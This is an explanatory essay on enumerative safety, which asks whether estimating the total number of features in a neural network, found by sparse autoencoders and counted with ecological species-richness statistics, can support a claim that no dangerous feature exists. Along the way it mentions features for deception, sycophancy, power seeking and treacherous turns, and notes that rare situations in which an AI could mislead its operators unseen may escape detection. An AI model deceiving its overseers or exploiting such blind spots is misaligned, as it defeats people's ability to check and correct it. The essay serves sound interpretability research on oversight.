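# What an estimate of a neural network's feature total can support in enumerative safety

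## Checking every feature for danger, and what a total would add

Enumerative safety is a proposal for showing that a neural network is safe to use. Researchers would list every property the network represents internally, check each one for danger (a representation of deceiving the user, for example), and vouch for the network because the list is complete. The idea dates from 2022 and comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains what a network does by studying its internal workings.

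Enumerative safety is appealing because a list of everything a network can represent would also bear on inputs that nobody thought to test. The list has to be complete, though, and the methods that produce it have no natural stopping point, so researchers can keep finding features without knowing how many remain. An estimate of the total would indicate how many are left, but whether that is enough to support a safety claim depends on what else the claim assumes.

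### Features and superposition

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which form a vector in a space with one dimension per number. Most of this research defines a feature as a direction in that space. The further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. The classic example uses the vectors that language models assign to single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as if one direction represented gender and another royalty.

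If every feature had a neuron to itself (one position in the row), a researcher could list the features by listing the neurons. But a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than the layer has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly.

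In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, produced the effect on purpose. They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The same two dimensions therefore held two, four or five features, depending on how rarely the features occurred. When features overlap, one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together, so this interference stays small.

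These were toy models, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much carries over to real networks. But superposition does fit what researchers see in real networks, especially the many neurons that respond to a mix of inputs.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces a list

To get a list out of a layer with overlapping features, researchers train a second, much simpler network on the first one's activations. This sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

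x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_M(x)·d_M

Each d is a direction of length one. Each f(x) is a number, zero or positive, that gives the strength of that direction on this input, and b is a constant offset. The M directions form the dictionary, and each entry is called a latent. To compute the strengths, the autoencoder multiplies x by a table of weights, adds constants and replaces every negative result with zero. Training keeps down both the total of the strengths and the reconstruction error, which is the part of x that the sum fails to reproduce. Keeping the total strength down makes the description sparse, because every active latent adds to it.

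Suppose a layer has only two numbers and the dictionary has three latents: d₁ = (1, 0), active on text about money; d₂ = (0, 1), active on text about law; and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), active on text about tax fraud. The autoencoder can write the activation (3, 4) exactly as either 3·d₁ + 4·d₂ or 5·d₃. The strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours the second, and the activation is recorded as tax fraud. Without d₃, the same activation would be recorded as money plus law. The reconstruction would still be exact, so the error would not reveal that a latent is missing.

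After training, people or other language models look at the texts that activate each latent and write a description of it. The described features make up the catalogue. Many papers call the latents "features", but a latent is something the autoencoder learned, and it may not correspond to anything the original model represents.

### The proposal of 2022 and 2023

In a section titled "The Strategic Picture of Superposition", Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for confidence that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They thought it unclear how anyone could show this with the tools then available, but saw promise in identifying and enumerating all of a model's features. This would amount to a "universal quantifier", or a logical "for all", over the basic units of the computation. If researchers checked the full list and found no deception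 feature, they could say "no feature of this model is a deception feature" instead of only "we saw no deception feature among those we examined". Elhage and colleagues also hoped for help with "unknown unknowns", the safety problems that nobody has thought to test for. A person reading through a full list would not need to guess at those in advance.

They qualified the proposal heavily in footnote 18. The aim is ultimately to say that a model does not carry out some class of behaviours. A full enumeration makes it easy to say that a certain feature does not exist, but they conceded that this "isn't quite what we want". A model that represents the world will also represent its unsavoury parts; a system that can follow the plot of a crime novel needs some representation of lying. So they suggested a subtler kind of claim, for example that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain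 circuits. A circuit is a set of features, with the weights that connect them, that together carry out a computation. A safety claim of this kind starts from the list of features but is about how they connect.

Chris Olah, the corresponding author of that paper, returned to the idea the following year in *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023). He observed that machine learning normally deals in averages over a known range of inputs, whereas a claim such as "this model will never lie" concerns the worst case, including inputs unlike anything in training. A complete set of features might offer "a hook to enumerate over", and so a way to cover, in some sense, all of a model's behaviour. This would require solving both superposition and the problem of scale, and he had some hope that features falling into organised families would help with scale. He called the idea vague and highly speculative,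 and thought the whole research direction had a significant chance of not working.

It is unclear who coined the phrase "enumerative safety". The 2022 toy-models paper sets out the idea in its section on the strategic picture but does not use the phrase there. The phrase was in print by May 2023, when *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) credited it to the 2022 paper. The note put the phrase in quotation marks, which suggests that researchers were already using it. A year later it had become a label for a school of thought. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) also traces the approach to the toy-models paper, and says that a model is safe if all its component features are safe and desirable for the task, and unsafe if any of them is harmful or has unknown behaviour.

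That blunt form is stronger than the original, and too strong. Under its second half, any model that can represent deception would count as unsafe. By the reasoning of the 2022 footnote, that includes any model with a decent grasp of the world. The qualification matters more than the slogan, and people can easily drop it when they repeat the idea.

### Why nobody knows how long the list should be

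The 2022 paper gives three ways to make enumeration possible. The first is to build models without superposition. The second is to find an ordinary model's feature directions after training, which is what sparse autoencoders attempt. The third combines the two by changing the model enough to make the later analysis easier.

The first way would have settled the count with no extra work, since each neuron would have represented one feature and the number of features would have equalled the number of neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried it and gave it up. They made the models' activity increasingly sparse, in the extreme case allowing only one active neuron at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things.

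Their explanation uses one neuron, which is either on or off, and four features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together, occur equally often and each call for a different next word. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly in that quarter of cases and has to guess among three words in the rest. Its average loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors the mixed neuron. Language models train on this kind of loss, so a count of neurons would not be a count of features even in a model without superposition.

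That leaves analysis after training. Elhage and colleagues noted the drawback that it is no longer easy to know how many features there are to enumerate, which is why an estimated total is of interest. Researchers have to choose how large a dictionary to train. For a single layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with anything from 512 to 131,072 latents and did most of their detailed work on one with 4,096. A dictionary's size therefore reflects how many features the researchers were prepared to look for, and by itself is weak evidence of how many the layer contains.

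Nor does the geometry of the layer supply the number. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues derived a tighter ceiling for their toy model from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If each feature is active with probability p, a layer of m dimensions can hold at most a number of features proportional to

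m / (p · ln(1/p)).

For a fixed p, this grows linearly with m, which is much more manageable than exponential growth, but it also depends heavily on p. If we ignore the constant of proportionality, which the result does not supply, the ceiling is about 145 features per dimension when each feature is active once in a thousand cases, and about 72,000 when each is active once in a million. Features that rare are plausible. Language models store facts about people with modest public profiles, including several people who wrote the 2022 paper, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. Using the formula as a ceiling on a real model would require knowing how rare its undiscovered features are.

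An early attempt to estimate the number of features shows how easily an estimate can go beyond the evidence. In December 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture published an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. The researchers first tested autoencoders on artificial data with twice as many known features as dimensions. The autoencoders recovered nearly all the features, even with dictionaries several times larger than necessary. Surplus latents tended to go dead, meaning that they never became active, so dead latents seemed to indicate that a dictionary had more latents than there were features to find. The researchers then tried the method on a small language model whose layers pass along vectors of 256 numbers, and found no dead latents, even in the largest dictionaries.

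One interpretation was that the model had more than 100,000 features, or about 390 per dimension. Conjecture called the evidence very weak and gave other possible causes, including noise in the data. In a later comment, the author suspected that the autoencoders had not been trained long enough, and regretted giving a specific figure because many people seemed to read too much into it despite the warnings.

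There is a further difficulty, which better statistics will not remove. A count needs a unit, and Elhage and colleagues could not settle on a definition of "feature". They weighed three:

- A feature is any function of the input. The number is then unlimited, and mixtures such as "cat plus car" count alongside "cat" and "car".
- A feature is a property that people can understand. The count then leaves out whatever people do not understand, and for a safety check those may be the entries that matter most.
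- A feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably give a neuron of its own.

They wrote with the third definition in mind, but admitted that it is slightly circular and of little help with features seen only in superposition. They also often imagined infinitely many possible features, with importance shrinking towards zero. If that picture is right, the total for a given model depends partly on how weakly the model can represent a feature for it still to count.

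Sharkey drew a different lesson from the uncertainty. He considered the hypothesis, which no observations yet supported, that the number of features is exponential in the number of neurons. In that case nobody could enumerate them, and researchers should instead try to understand the process that constructs them, much as a programmer can understand a program without going through every possible input. He argued that this is difficult with ordinary layers, because the only general way to find out which output features they construct is to run them. As a speculative first step, he proposed using bilinear layers instead. These multiply two weighted sums of their input, which lets an analyst trace each output feature back to pairs of input features. An estimate of the total could thus show that there are too many features to enumerate, rather than helping to complete the enumeration.

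### The safety claim as an argument

Even if N is manageable, the claim that the catalogue is complete and the model is safe needs five premises.

1. The model has at most N features.
2. The catalogue holds N distinct features of that model.
3. Those N include the features that the model holds across several layers, as well as those that sit in a single one.
4. The people or programs that checked the catalogue judged every entry correctly, and judged none of them dangerous.
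5. Dangerous behaviour requires a feature that a checker could recognise as dangerous.

Therefore, the model will not behave dangerously.

The argument is valid. If there are at most N features and the catalogue holds N different ones, none is missing. If none is missing and the checkers judged each one correctly, the model has no recognisably dangerous feature, so by the last premise it cannot behave dangerously. The third premise follows from the first two if N counts the features of the whole model. It is stated separately because a dictionary, and any total derived from it, usually covers only the activations at one place in the network.

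An estimated total can support the first premise only if it is an upper limit, because the premise is that there are "at most N" features. The figure from Conjecture, even if it had held up, was a lower limit, so it could have shown that a catalogue of 50,000 entries was too short but not that one of 200,000 was long enough. Estimators that infer a total from the rate at which new features turn up, or from a similar calculation, differ in whether they give an upper limit.

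The margin of error also matters. If the estimate is 10,000 features, give or take 3 per cent, a catalogue of 10,000 distinct entries could still be missing up to 300. That is a small share, but the conclusion is about every feature, so it fails if even one is missing.

Checking the second premise requires both the total, N, and a count of the distinct features in the catalogue. The size of the dictionary may overstate that count, because it can include dead latents, several latents for the same feature, and latents that reflect only the autoencoder's training. If a few hundred latents of that last kind were counted, the catalogue could appear to reach exactly N while missing a few hundred real features.

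The total does not support the remaining premises, because they could be true or false with the same N and the same number of entries.

To test the third premise, suppose that two models have the same features in the one layer that researchers have studied. The second model also has features spread thinly over several layers, so that none of them shows up cleanly in the studied layer. The catalogue is then complete for only the first model, although the estimated number of features is the same for both.

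The total doesn't help with the fourth, judging each entry correctly. Two copies of a catalogue could differ only in their description of one latent, which is active when the model is misleading a user. If the latent is labelled "persuasive writing" in one copy and described accurately in the other, both copies still have the same number of entries and match the total equally well. Judging an entry takes other evidence. According to Bricken and colleagues, a useful decomposition is one where people can interpret both when each feature is active and how it affects later layers. A checker would have to get both right for all N features.

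The 2022 footnote undermines the fifth premise, which is about how behaviour arises from features. Suppose two models have identical lists of features, including one for deception. The first model uses that feature to recognise lies in stories people ask it to summarise, while the second uses it to lie. Neither the list nor a count of the features on it can distinguish the two models.

*Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, reports features for unsafe code, bias, sycophancy, deception, power seeking and dangerous or criminal information. The paper says that the mere existence of these features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. It recommends studying when the features become active, and says a satisfactory analysis would probably have to cover the circuits they take part in. On a strict reading of premise 4, Claude 3 Sonnet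 fails the check just by having these features, however it behaves, and any model of similar ability presumably would too.

The premise can also fail in the opposite direction, because a model may be dangerous even when the check finds no dangerous feature. Harm might come from a combination of features that each look innocent, or from a feature the checker cannot interpret. Elhage and colleagues wanted their definition of a feature to include those that people do not understand. They gave the example of AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, which might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described. A checker could record that such a feature exists but would have no basis for calling it safe or dangerous.

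One could repair the premise, following the footnote, by claiming only that the worrying features stay out of the circuits that drive the model's actions. The checkers would then have to examine the connections between features as well as the features themselves. A catalogue of 10,000 features contains about 50 million possible pairs, and circuits of three or more features would add to that number.

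## What a discovery curve can bound

A claim of completeness requires an upper limit on the number of features. Even good statistical methods for estimating how many kinds of thing a search has missed give only a lower limit on the total or the rate at which more searching will find new kinds. An upper limit requires an extra assumption about how rare a feature can be, one that cannot be derived from the sample.

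### Counting what a sample has missed

The methods come from ecology. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) describes how the naturalist Corbet trapped butterflies for two years and counted how often he caught each species. He caught 118 species only once, 74 twice and 44 three times. The species caught once matter most, because a search that keeps finding new species has probably missed many others. The statistician Fisher calculated that two more years of trapping should add 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + …, or 75 new species.

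Researchers could do the same with a model by treating each document as one trapping session and noting which features become active in it. If they note only presence or absence, a long document about one subject does not count as hundreds of sightings. Let m be the number of documents, Q₁ the number of features active in exactly one of them, and Q₂ the number active in exactly two. The Chao lower bound is then

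total ≥ found + Q₁² / (2·Q₂).

*Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) traces the lower bound on the number of species to an inequality that Chao derived in 1987 for estimating the size of a population from capture records.

If a feature has probability p of appearing in a document, we expect to see it in λ = mp of m documents. For small p, the chance of never seeing it is about e^(−λ), the chance of seeing it once is about λ·e^(−λ), and the chance of seeing it twice is about ½·λ²·e^(−λ). Adding these up over all features gives the expected numbers of features seen never (Q₀), once (Q₁) and twice (Q₂). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives Q₁² ≤ 2·Q₂·Q₀, so Q₀ is at least Q₁²/(2·Q₂). The course page *deriving the chao1 estimator for species richness* goes through the same steps with exact probabilities. The two sides are equal only if every feature is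 equally common. Real features differ enormously in frequency, so the number missing can be far above the bound.

The Good–Turing estimate predicts how many new features the next document will contain, not the total number of features. A feature that appears in only one of the m sampled documents would have been new if that document had been sampled last. There are Q₁ such features, so the last document adds Q₁/m new features on average, and the next one should add about as many.

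In the original version, each observation belongs to a single species. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, analysed the case where one observation can show many features. Q₁/m is then an expected number of new features, which can exceed 1. Their model assumes that each feature has its own fixed probability of appearing, independently of the other features and of the other samples. Under that assumption, the mean squared error is at worst proportional to W/m, where W is the average number of features per sample. They showed that no method can improve on this worst case by more than a constant factor.

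In an invented example, researchers run 10 million documents through a model with a perfect detector, which registers every feature whenever it is active. They find 900,000 features, of which 60,000 appear in exactly one document and 30,000 in exactly two. The Chao formula adds 60,000² / (2 × 30,000) = 60,000 unseen features, so the total is at least 960,000. The Good–Turing rate is 60,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.006, or one new feature about every 167 documents.

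The catalogue is *at most* 94 per cent complete, because 960,000 is a lower limit on the total number of features.

### Features too rare to leave a trace

Suppose the model has another 10 million features, each with a 10⁻¹⁰ probability of appearing in a given document. Over 10 million documents, each feature has a one in a thousand chance of appearing. About 10,000 of them would appear, all but a handful just once.

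Those 10,000 could easily be among the 60,000 features that the researchers saw once. The other 50,000, together with the 30,000 seen twice, imply at least about 42,000 missing features of the ordinary kind. The total is then near 10.9 million, and the catalogue holds about 8 per cent of it, even though the data are the same as before. The Chao lower bound of 960,000 is still correct, but it does not show that the catalogue is missing ten million features.

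A flat curve would not rule this out either. *richness estimation*, a guide to ecological software, says that if no species turns up exactly once, the unseen pool is "to first order, empty". But if the ten million rare features each had a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, the researchers would most likely see none of them in 10 million documents, and the curve could still level off completely.

Extrapolating the curve doesn't get much further. Fisher's alternating sum, which Good and Toulmin later generalised, becomes unstable when the forecast covers more new data than the original sample, because its terms then grow. *Estimating the number of unseen species* describes better methods, which extend the reach to roughly ln n times a sample of size n, or about 16 times a sample of 10 million documents. Seeing most of the features that each appear in a document with probability 10⁻¹⁰ would take at least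 a thousand times that sample.

Even the rate of new finds can be hard to estimate. It falls towards zero as documents accumulate, so always guessing zero would give a shrinking error. A useful method has to reduce the error relative to the rate. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues proved in *Consistent estimation of the missing mass for feature models* (2019) that no method can do this for every possible pattern of feature frequencies. Their proof relies on patterns in which only about one feature, on average, has appeared exactly once, however large the sample, and that is too few to determine the rate. This is a problem for claims of completeness, because a researcher who had found nearly every feature would also have few that had appeared exactly once.

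Ayed and colleagues also showed that Q₁/m does converge in this relative sense if frequencies fall off in a regular way among the rarest features. Statisticians often make this kind of assumption. Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet (2022) explain in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* that a method that must work for every distribution has to allow for the worst one, which can make it unreliable in practice. The assumption they adopt allows frequencies to fall off as a power law. It also implies infinitely many kinds, so it helps to forecast future finds but can't be used to estimate a total.

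Assuming a minimum frequency for the missing features gives an upper limit on their number, but that limit depends almost entirely on the minimum assumed. In the example, the missing features together produce about 0.006 new finds per document. If each has a probability of at least 10⁻⁸ per document, there could be at most 0.006 / 10⁻⁸, or 600,000, of them. If the minimum is 10⁻¹⁰, there could be up to 60 million.

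### Curves plotted against dictionary size

Researchers have no perfect detector for a model's features. They see the features through a dictionary, and running more text through a single dictionary can never reveal more than its own latents. The Chao formula would then estimate how many of those latents ever become active, but not how many features the dictionary has not learned. So researchers train dictionaries of increasing size and plot the number of latents they get. This produces a different kind of discovery curve, and the estimators do not apply to it.

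Corbet's butterflies arrived by chance, one at a time. Latents do not, because training adjusts all of them together to reconstruct the same text. Training also discourages duplicates, so the number of latents "seen twice" has no clear meaning, and without it there is no Q₂ to put in the formula. (Comparing two separately trained dictionaries would bring back a kind of second sighting, with difficulties of its own.)

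The kinds being counted also change with dictionary size. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a single "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The count has risen by ten, but it is unclear how many new features researchers have discovered. If some features are continuous surfaces rather than single directions, larger dictionaries might keep dividing them indefinitely. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives mathematical conditions under which one dictionary is more economical than any other, but researchers would first have to show that a real model meets them.

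### What happened with Claude 3 Sonnet

In the largest experiment of this kind described here, from May 2024, Anthropic's researchers trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, halfway through the model. The residual stream is the running sum to which each layer adds its output. They called a latent dead if it stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. In the smallest dictionary 2 per cent of latents were dead, in the middle one 35 per cent and in the largest 65 per cent. That leaves roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live latents.

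These numbers are evidence against treating dead latents as a sign that a dictionary has run out of features to find, as Conjecture did with artificial data. By that logic, the middle dictionary had already run out at about 2.7 million living latents, yet the next one had more than four times as many. The researchers expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents, so the dead share partly reflects the training method. Some latents counted as dead may also just be rarely active. A latent that activates once in 100 million tokens has about a 90 per cent chance of not activating in a sample of 10 million.

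The researchers then tested whether the dictionaries had latents for particular concepts. They gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. The model could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in the largest dictionary the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. We can't estimate the feature total by dividing 12 million by 0.6, because London boroughs come up in text far more often than most concepts a model has learned.

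The more informative result concerns frequency. The researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and measured how often each name occurred in text similar to the training data. For all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below

1 / (number of living latents).

With 12 million living latents, the frequency at which a concept is likely to have its own latent is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of living latents, the three dictionaries' results fell roughly on the same S-shaped curve. By this rule, finding a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take around a billion living latents.

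The rule gives the size of the search needed to find a concept of known frequency, but not the number of concepts or the frequency of the rarest one. The researchers speculated about a link to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item occurs about 1/n as often as the most common one. If features follow that pattern, each larger dictionary would uncover more, rarer features, and the pattern itself would set no limit on their number.

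The tested concepts all have simple one-word names, so the rule might not hold for something like a tendency to conceal intentions. The model may also represent a concept without giving it a direction of its own. The paper's example is New York City, which "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify. The dictionary may therefore lack some of the boroughs because the model never had separate features for them.

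The compute required also rises quickly. The researchers reasoned that the amount of training text would have to grow in proportion to the number of features, and compute scales with the dictionary's size multiplied by the length of training. A billion living latents is about 83 times as many as 12 million, so the compute would rise by a factor of about 83², or nearly 7,000.

### The totals in print

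*Scaling Monosemanticity* gives no estimate of how many features there are and says it is unclear how to recognise a complete set, "if that's even the right frame". The paper describes it as quite likely that the set it found is orders of magnitude short. It also says that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing than training the model did, unless someone found far more efficient methods.

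The following year, Dario Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that "there may actually be a billion or more concepts in even a small model". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, knows the work well, but he presents the figure as a belief and gives no calculation. It happens to match the paper's example of a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, though he does not mention that example. His "over 30 million" is close to the full size of the largest dictionary, including the dead latents. Counting only the 12 million live latents, researchers would have found at most 1.2 per cent of a billion concepts.

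"A billion or more" is a lower limit, like Conjecture's earlier figure, so a catalogue could contain a billion features and still be incomplete.

### Whether capacity supplies the missing limit

It may be possible to derive an upper limit on the number of features mathematically from a layer's fixed width, instead of from the sample. The compressed-sensing bound in the toy-models paper can't provide this limit, because it depends on feature frequencies that nobody knows.

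*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two requirements that people often conflate. The model has to represent features linearly, as directions that add up, and later layers have to be able to read each feature linearly, with a weighted sum. Adding the second requirement lowers the capacity, but a layer can still store a number of features that is exponential in its number of neurons.

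A standard calculation with random directions shows that a layer of 10,000 dimensions can fit at least 70 billion directions if any two may overlap by up to 0.1, on a scale where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. If the permitted overlap is 0.2, more than 10⁴³ fit. An upper limit has to be at least as large as these numbers, and it changes enormously with the overlap one decides to tolerate.

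Computing with features takes more capacity than storing them, because the model needs weights to work out when each feature should be active. The number of bits in those weights puts a rough ceiling on the number of features. The table of weights between two layers of 8,192 neurons has about 67 million entries. At 16 bits each, that is about a billion bits, enough to settle at most a billion independent yes-or-no choices, so the table can't specify more than about a billion features that are all unrelated to one another. For a whole model with 70 billion weights, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 1.1 trillion features.

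These upper limits hold only for unrelated features. A model that represents 1,000 towns and 1,000 occupations could form a million combinations, such as "baker in Leeds", with a single rule that takes up very few of its weights. If such combinations count as features, the total can exceed these limits.

Even a valid ceiling is of little use unless the model's actual feature count is close to it. Suppose a layer could hold a billion features but holds only 2 million, and researchers find them all. Measured against the ceiling, their complete catalogue would appear to cover 0.2 per cent of the features. They would be unable to distinguish it from a catalogue that really was missing 998 million.

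### Coverage by count and coverage by use

"Coverage" can refer to two quantities, and confusing them makes a catalogue look much more complete than it is. Coverage by count is the share of all features that the catalogue contains. Coverage by use is the share of feature activations, on a stated body of text, that belong to catalogued features. In the literature on species, "coverage" usually means something close to coverage by use. *A New Estimator for the Number of Species in a Population* (2008), for example, defines it as the total probability of the species already observed.

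Good–Turing gives a good estimate of coverage by use, the share of feature activations that belong to features already in the catalogue. Suppose the average document in the invented example has 100 active features. On average, about 0.006 features per document are new, so coverage by use is about 99.994 per cent. This is true whether or not the ten million rare features exist.

| | Without the rare features | With ten million rare features |
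|---|---|---|
| Total number of features | about 960,000 | about 10.9 million |
| New features per document | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Coverage by use | 99.994% | 99.994% |
| Coverage by count | about 94% | about 8% |

The researchers would also have to account for whatever a real dictionary fails to reconstruct. The Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activations, and the remainder may include activity from features that no latent represents.

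Some published feature counts also measure use. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculate a number of "effective features" from each latent's share of the total activation. If p₁, p₂ and so on are those shares, the number is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ).

For 1,000 latents with equal shares, F is 1,000. Adding a million rare latents that together account for 0.1 per cent of the activation raises F only to about 1,015. This small rise suits the purpose of F, which is to measure how many neurons the layer would need to carry the same information without interference. But using F as a count of all the latents would miss almost all of the million rare ones.

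Coverage by use does support a completeness claim that is limited to features above a stated minimum frequency. Suppose again that documents have 100 active features on average. The features' probabilities of being active in a document then add up to 100, so at most 100 million features can have a probability of one in a million or more. A perfect detector that examines 23 million documents has at most about a 1 in 10 billion chance of missing any given one of these features, and therefore at most about a 1 per cent chance of missing any at all. Researchers could make this claim without knowing the total number of features.

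But dangerous concepts may well lie below the chosen minimum. Detailed instructions for making a weapon are rare in ordinary text, as are situations in which an AI system could mislead its operators without being caught. *Scaling Monosemanticity* takes its examples of latents for biological weapons, treacherous turns and biding one's time from the largest of its three dictionaries. The paper doesn't report whether the smaller ones lacked these latents, but given the frequency rule, we would expect them to miss rare concepts.

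A feature that is rare in the sample may not be rare in use. If a feature has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of activating on each request, a service handling a billion requests a day would activate it by chance about once every ten days, but a person who knows which prompt activates it can do so every time. Features that matter mainly in conversation may also be more common in use than in the sample, because the text used to train the Sonnet dictionaries contained none of Claude's formatted dialogue with users.

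Adding text about a dangerous concept to the sample makes the concept more frequent, which should help researchers find the corresponding features. But they have to think of the danger before they can choose the text, so this does not help with "unknown unknowns".

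## Features that dictionary learning misses

An estimated total covers only the features that the search method can find. If a naturalist sets traps only by day, the catch can't be used to estimate how many species fly at night, and the discovery curve will level off whether or not any exist. Dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, may similarly miss features that are too rare to be worth a latent, features that are curves or surfaces instead of single directions, and features in a part of the activation that dictionaries of every size have so far failed to reproduce.

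### Too rare to earn a latent

In July 2024, two months after the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Olah wrote about missing features in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes. A dictionary of 13 million features had entries for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features, all of them rarer. Memorised passages might also have their own features, which could be numerous and rarely active. He compared all these features to dark matter and wrote that they might be the vast majority. Without much more efficient methods, he thought, finding features below a certain frequency might be effectively impossible.

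A hundred times 13 million is 1.3 billion, close to the "billion or more" that Amodei gave the following year. But the argument is rough, because it assumes that the model has a separate feature for each coffee shop, and it applies a ratio from one city to everything the model knows.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show why training passes over rare features. Suppose every feature is a single direction, either absent or present at full strength. If a feature has no latent, the autoencoder incurs a loss of 1 each time the feature occurs. If it has one, the reconstruction is exact and only a sparsity penalty, λ, remains. A latent for a feature of frequency p therefore lowers the average loss by

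p · (1 − λ).

An autoencoder with N latents performs best when its latents represent the N most frequent features. Whether a feature is dangerous makes no difference, so a dangerous feature that occurs once in a billion tokens will be left out before any harmless one that occurs twice as often.

In this simple case, missing features show up as a loss that keeps falling as the dictionary grows. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), the loss from features without a latent is proportional to N^−α, where N is the number of latents in the dictionary. With α = 0.5, cutting that loss to a tenth requires a dictionary 100 times larger.

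Rare features also have too few examples. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained dictionaries of up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. The amount of text needed for training to settle grew as about the 0.65th power of the number of latents. Ten times as many latents therefore required about 4.5 times as much text, leaving each latent with less than half as many examples on average. They noted that this trend must eventually break, because the number of examples per latent would otherwise approach zero.

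### Curves and surfaces

Some features may take more than one direction to represent. A model could represent the days of the week as points on a circle, with "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites earlier work that found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama. Each point on a circle defines its own direction, so one manifold can be counted as one feature or as infinitely many.

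Michaud and colleagues worked out how a manifold could crowd other features out of a dictionary. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy parts of the space at right angles to each other. Real features break both assumptions, as they acknowledge, but the simplification lets them write the total loss as a sum over features:

total loss = Σ pᵢ · Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N.

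Here pᵢ is the frequency of feature i, nᵢ is the number of latents it gets, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains each time the feature occurs. Training has to divide the N latents among the features to minimize the sum.

An autoencoder needs only one latent to represent a single direction, but it can keep benefiting from extra latents when it represents a circle. Four latents pointing right, up, left and down can together reproduce every point on a circle of radius 1 exactly, but a point halfway between right and up needs a strength of 0.71 from each of two latents, or 1.41 in total. A fifth latent pointing straight at that point would need a strength of only 1. Training penalises total strength, so the fifth latent lowers the loss, and so do further latents, each active on a shorter arc. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly until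 dozens of latents "tiled" the circle.

Each additional latent can go to a feature that has none or to a manifold that already has many. Suppose that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that a feature's remaining loss falls as n^−β when it has n latents. The best division is one where moving a latent between features brings no gain. The number of latents for the i-th feature, nᵢ, is then proportional to i^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β).

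If β is larger than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the most common features take a fixed share of the latents however many there are, and the number of features found grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

When α is 0.5 and β is 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times larger finds about five times as many features. About a third of its latents go to the single most common feature.

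A single manifold can take up most of an autoencoder's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most frequent feature was a manifold and every other feature was a single direction, with α set to 0.5. When β was far below α, an autoencoder with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features. Each ordinary feature takes one latent, so the manifold must have taken about 97 million. This allocation still minimised the loss because, under the assumed frequencies, the most common feature occurs about 5 billion times as often as the 3-millionth.

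Counting latents in this simulation would give 100 million features. Counting all the tiles of the manifold as one feature would give 3 million, and that count would rise more and more slowly as latents were added. It would slow because new latents were tiling the manifold, but it would look as if few features were left to find.

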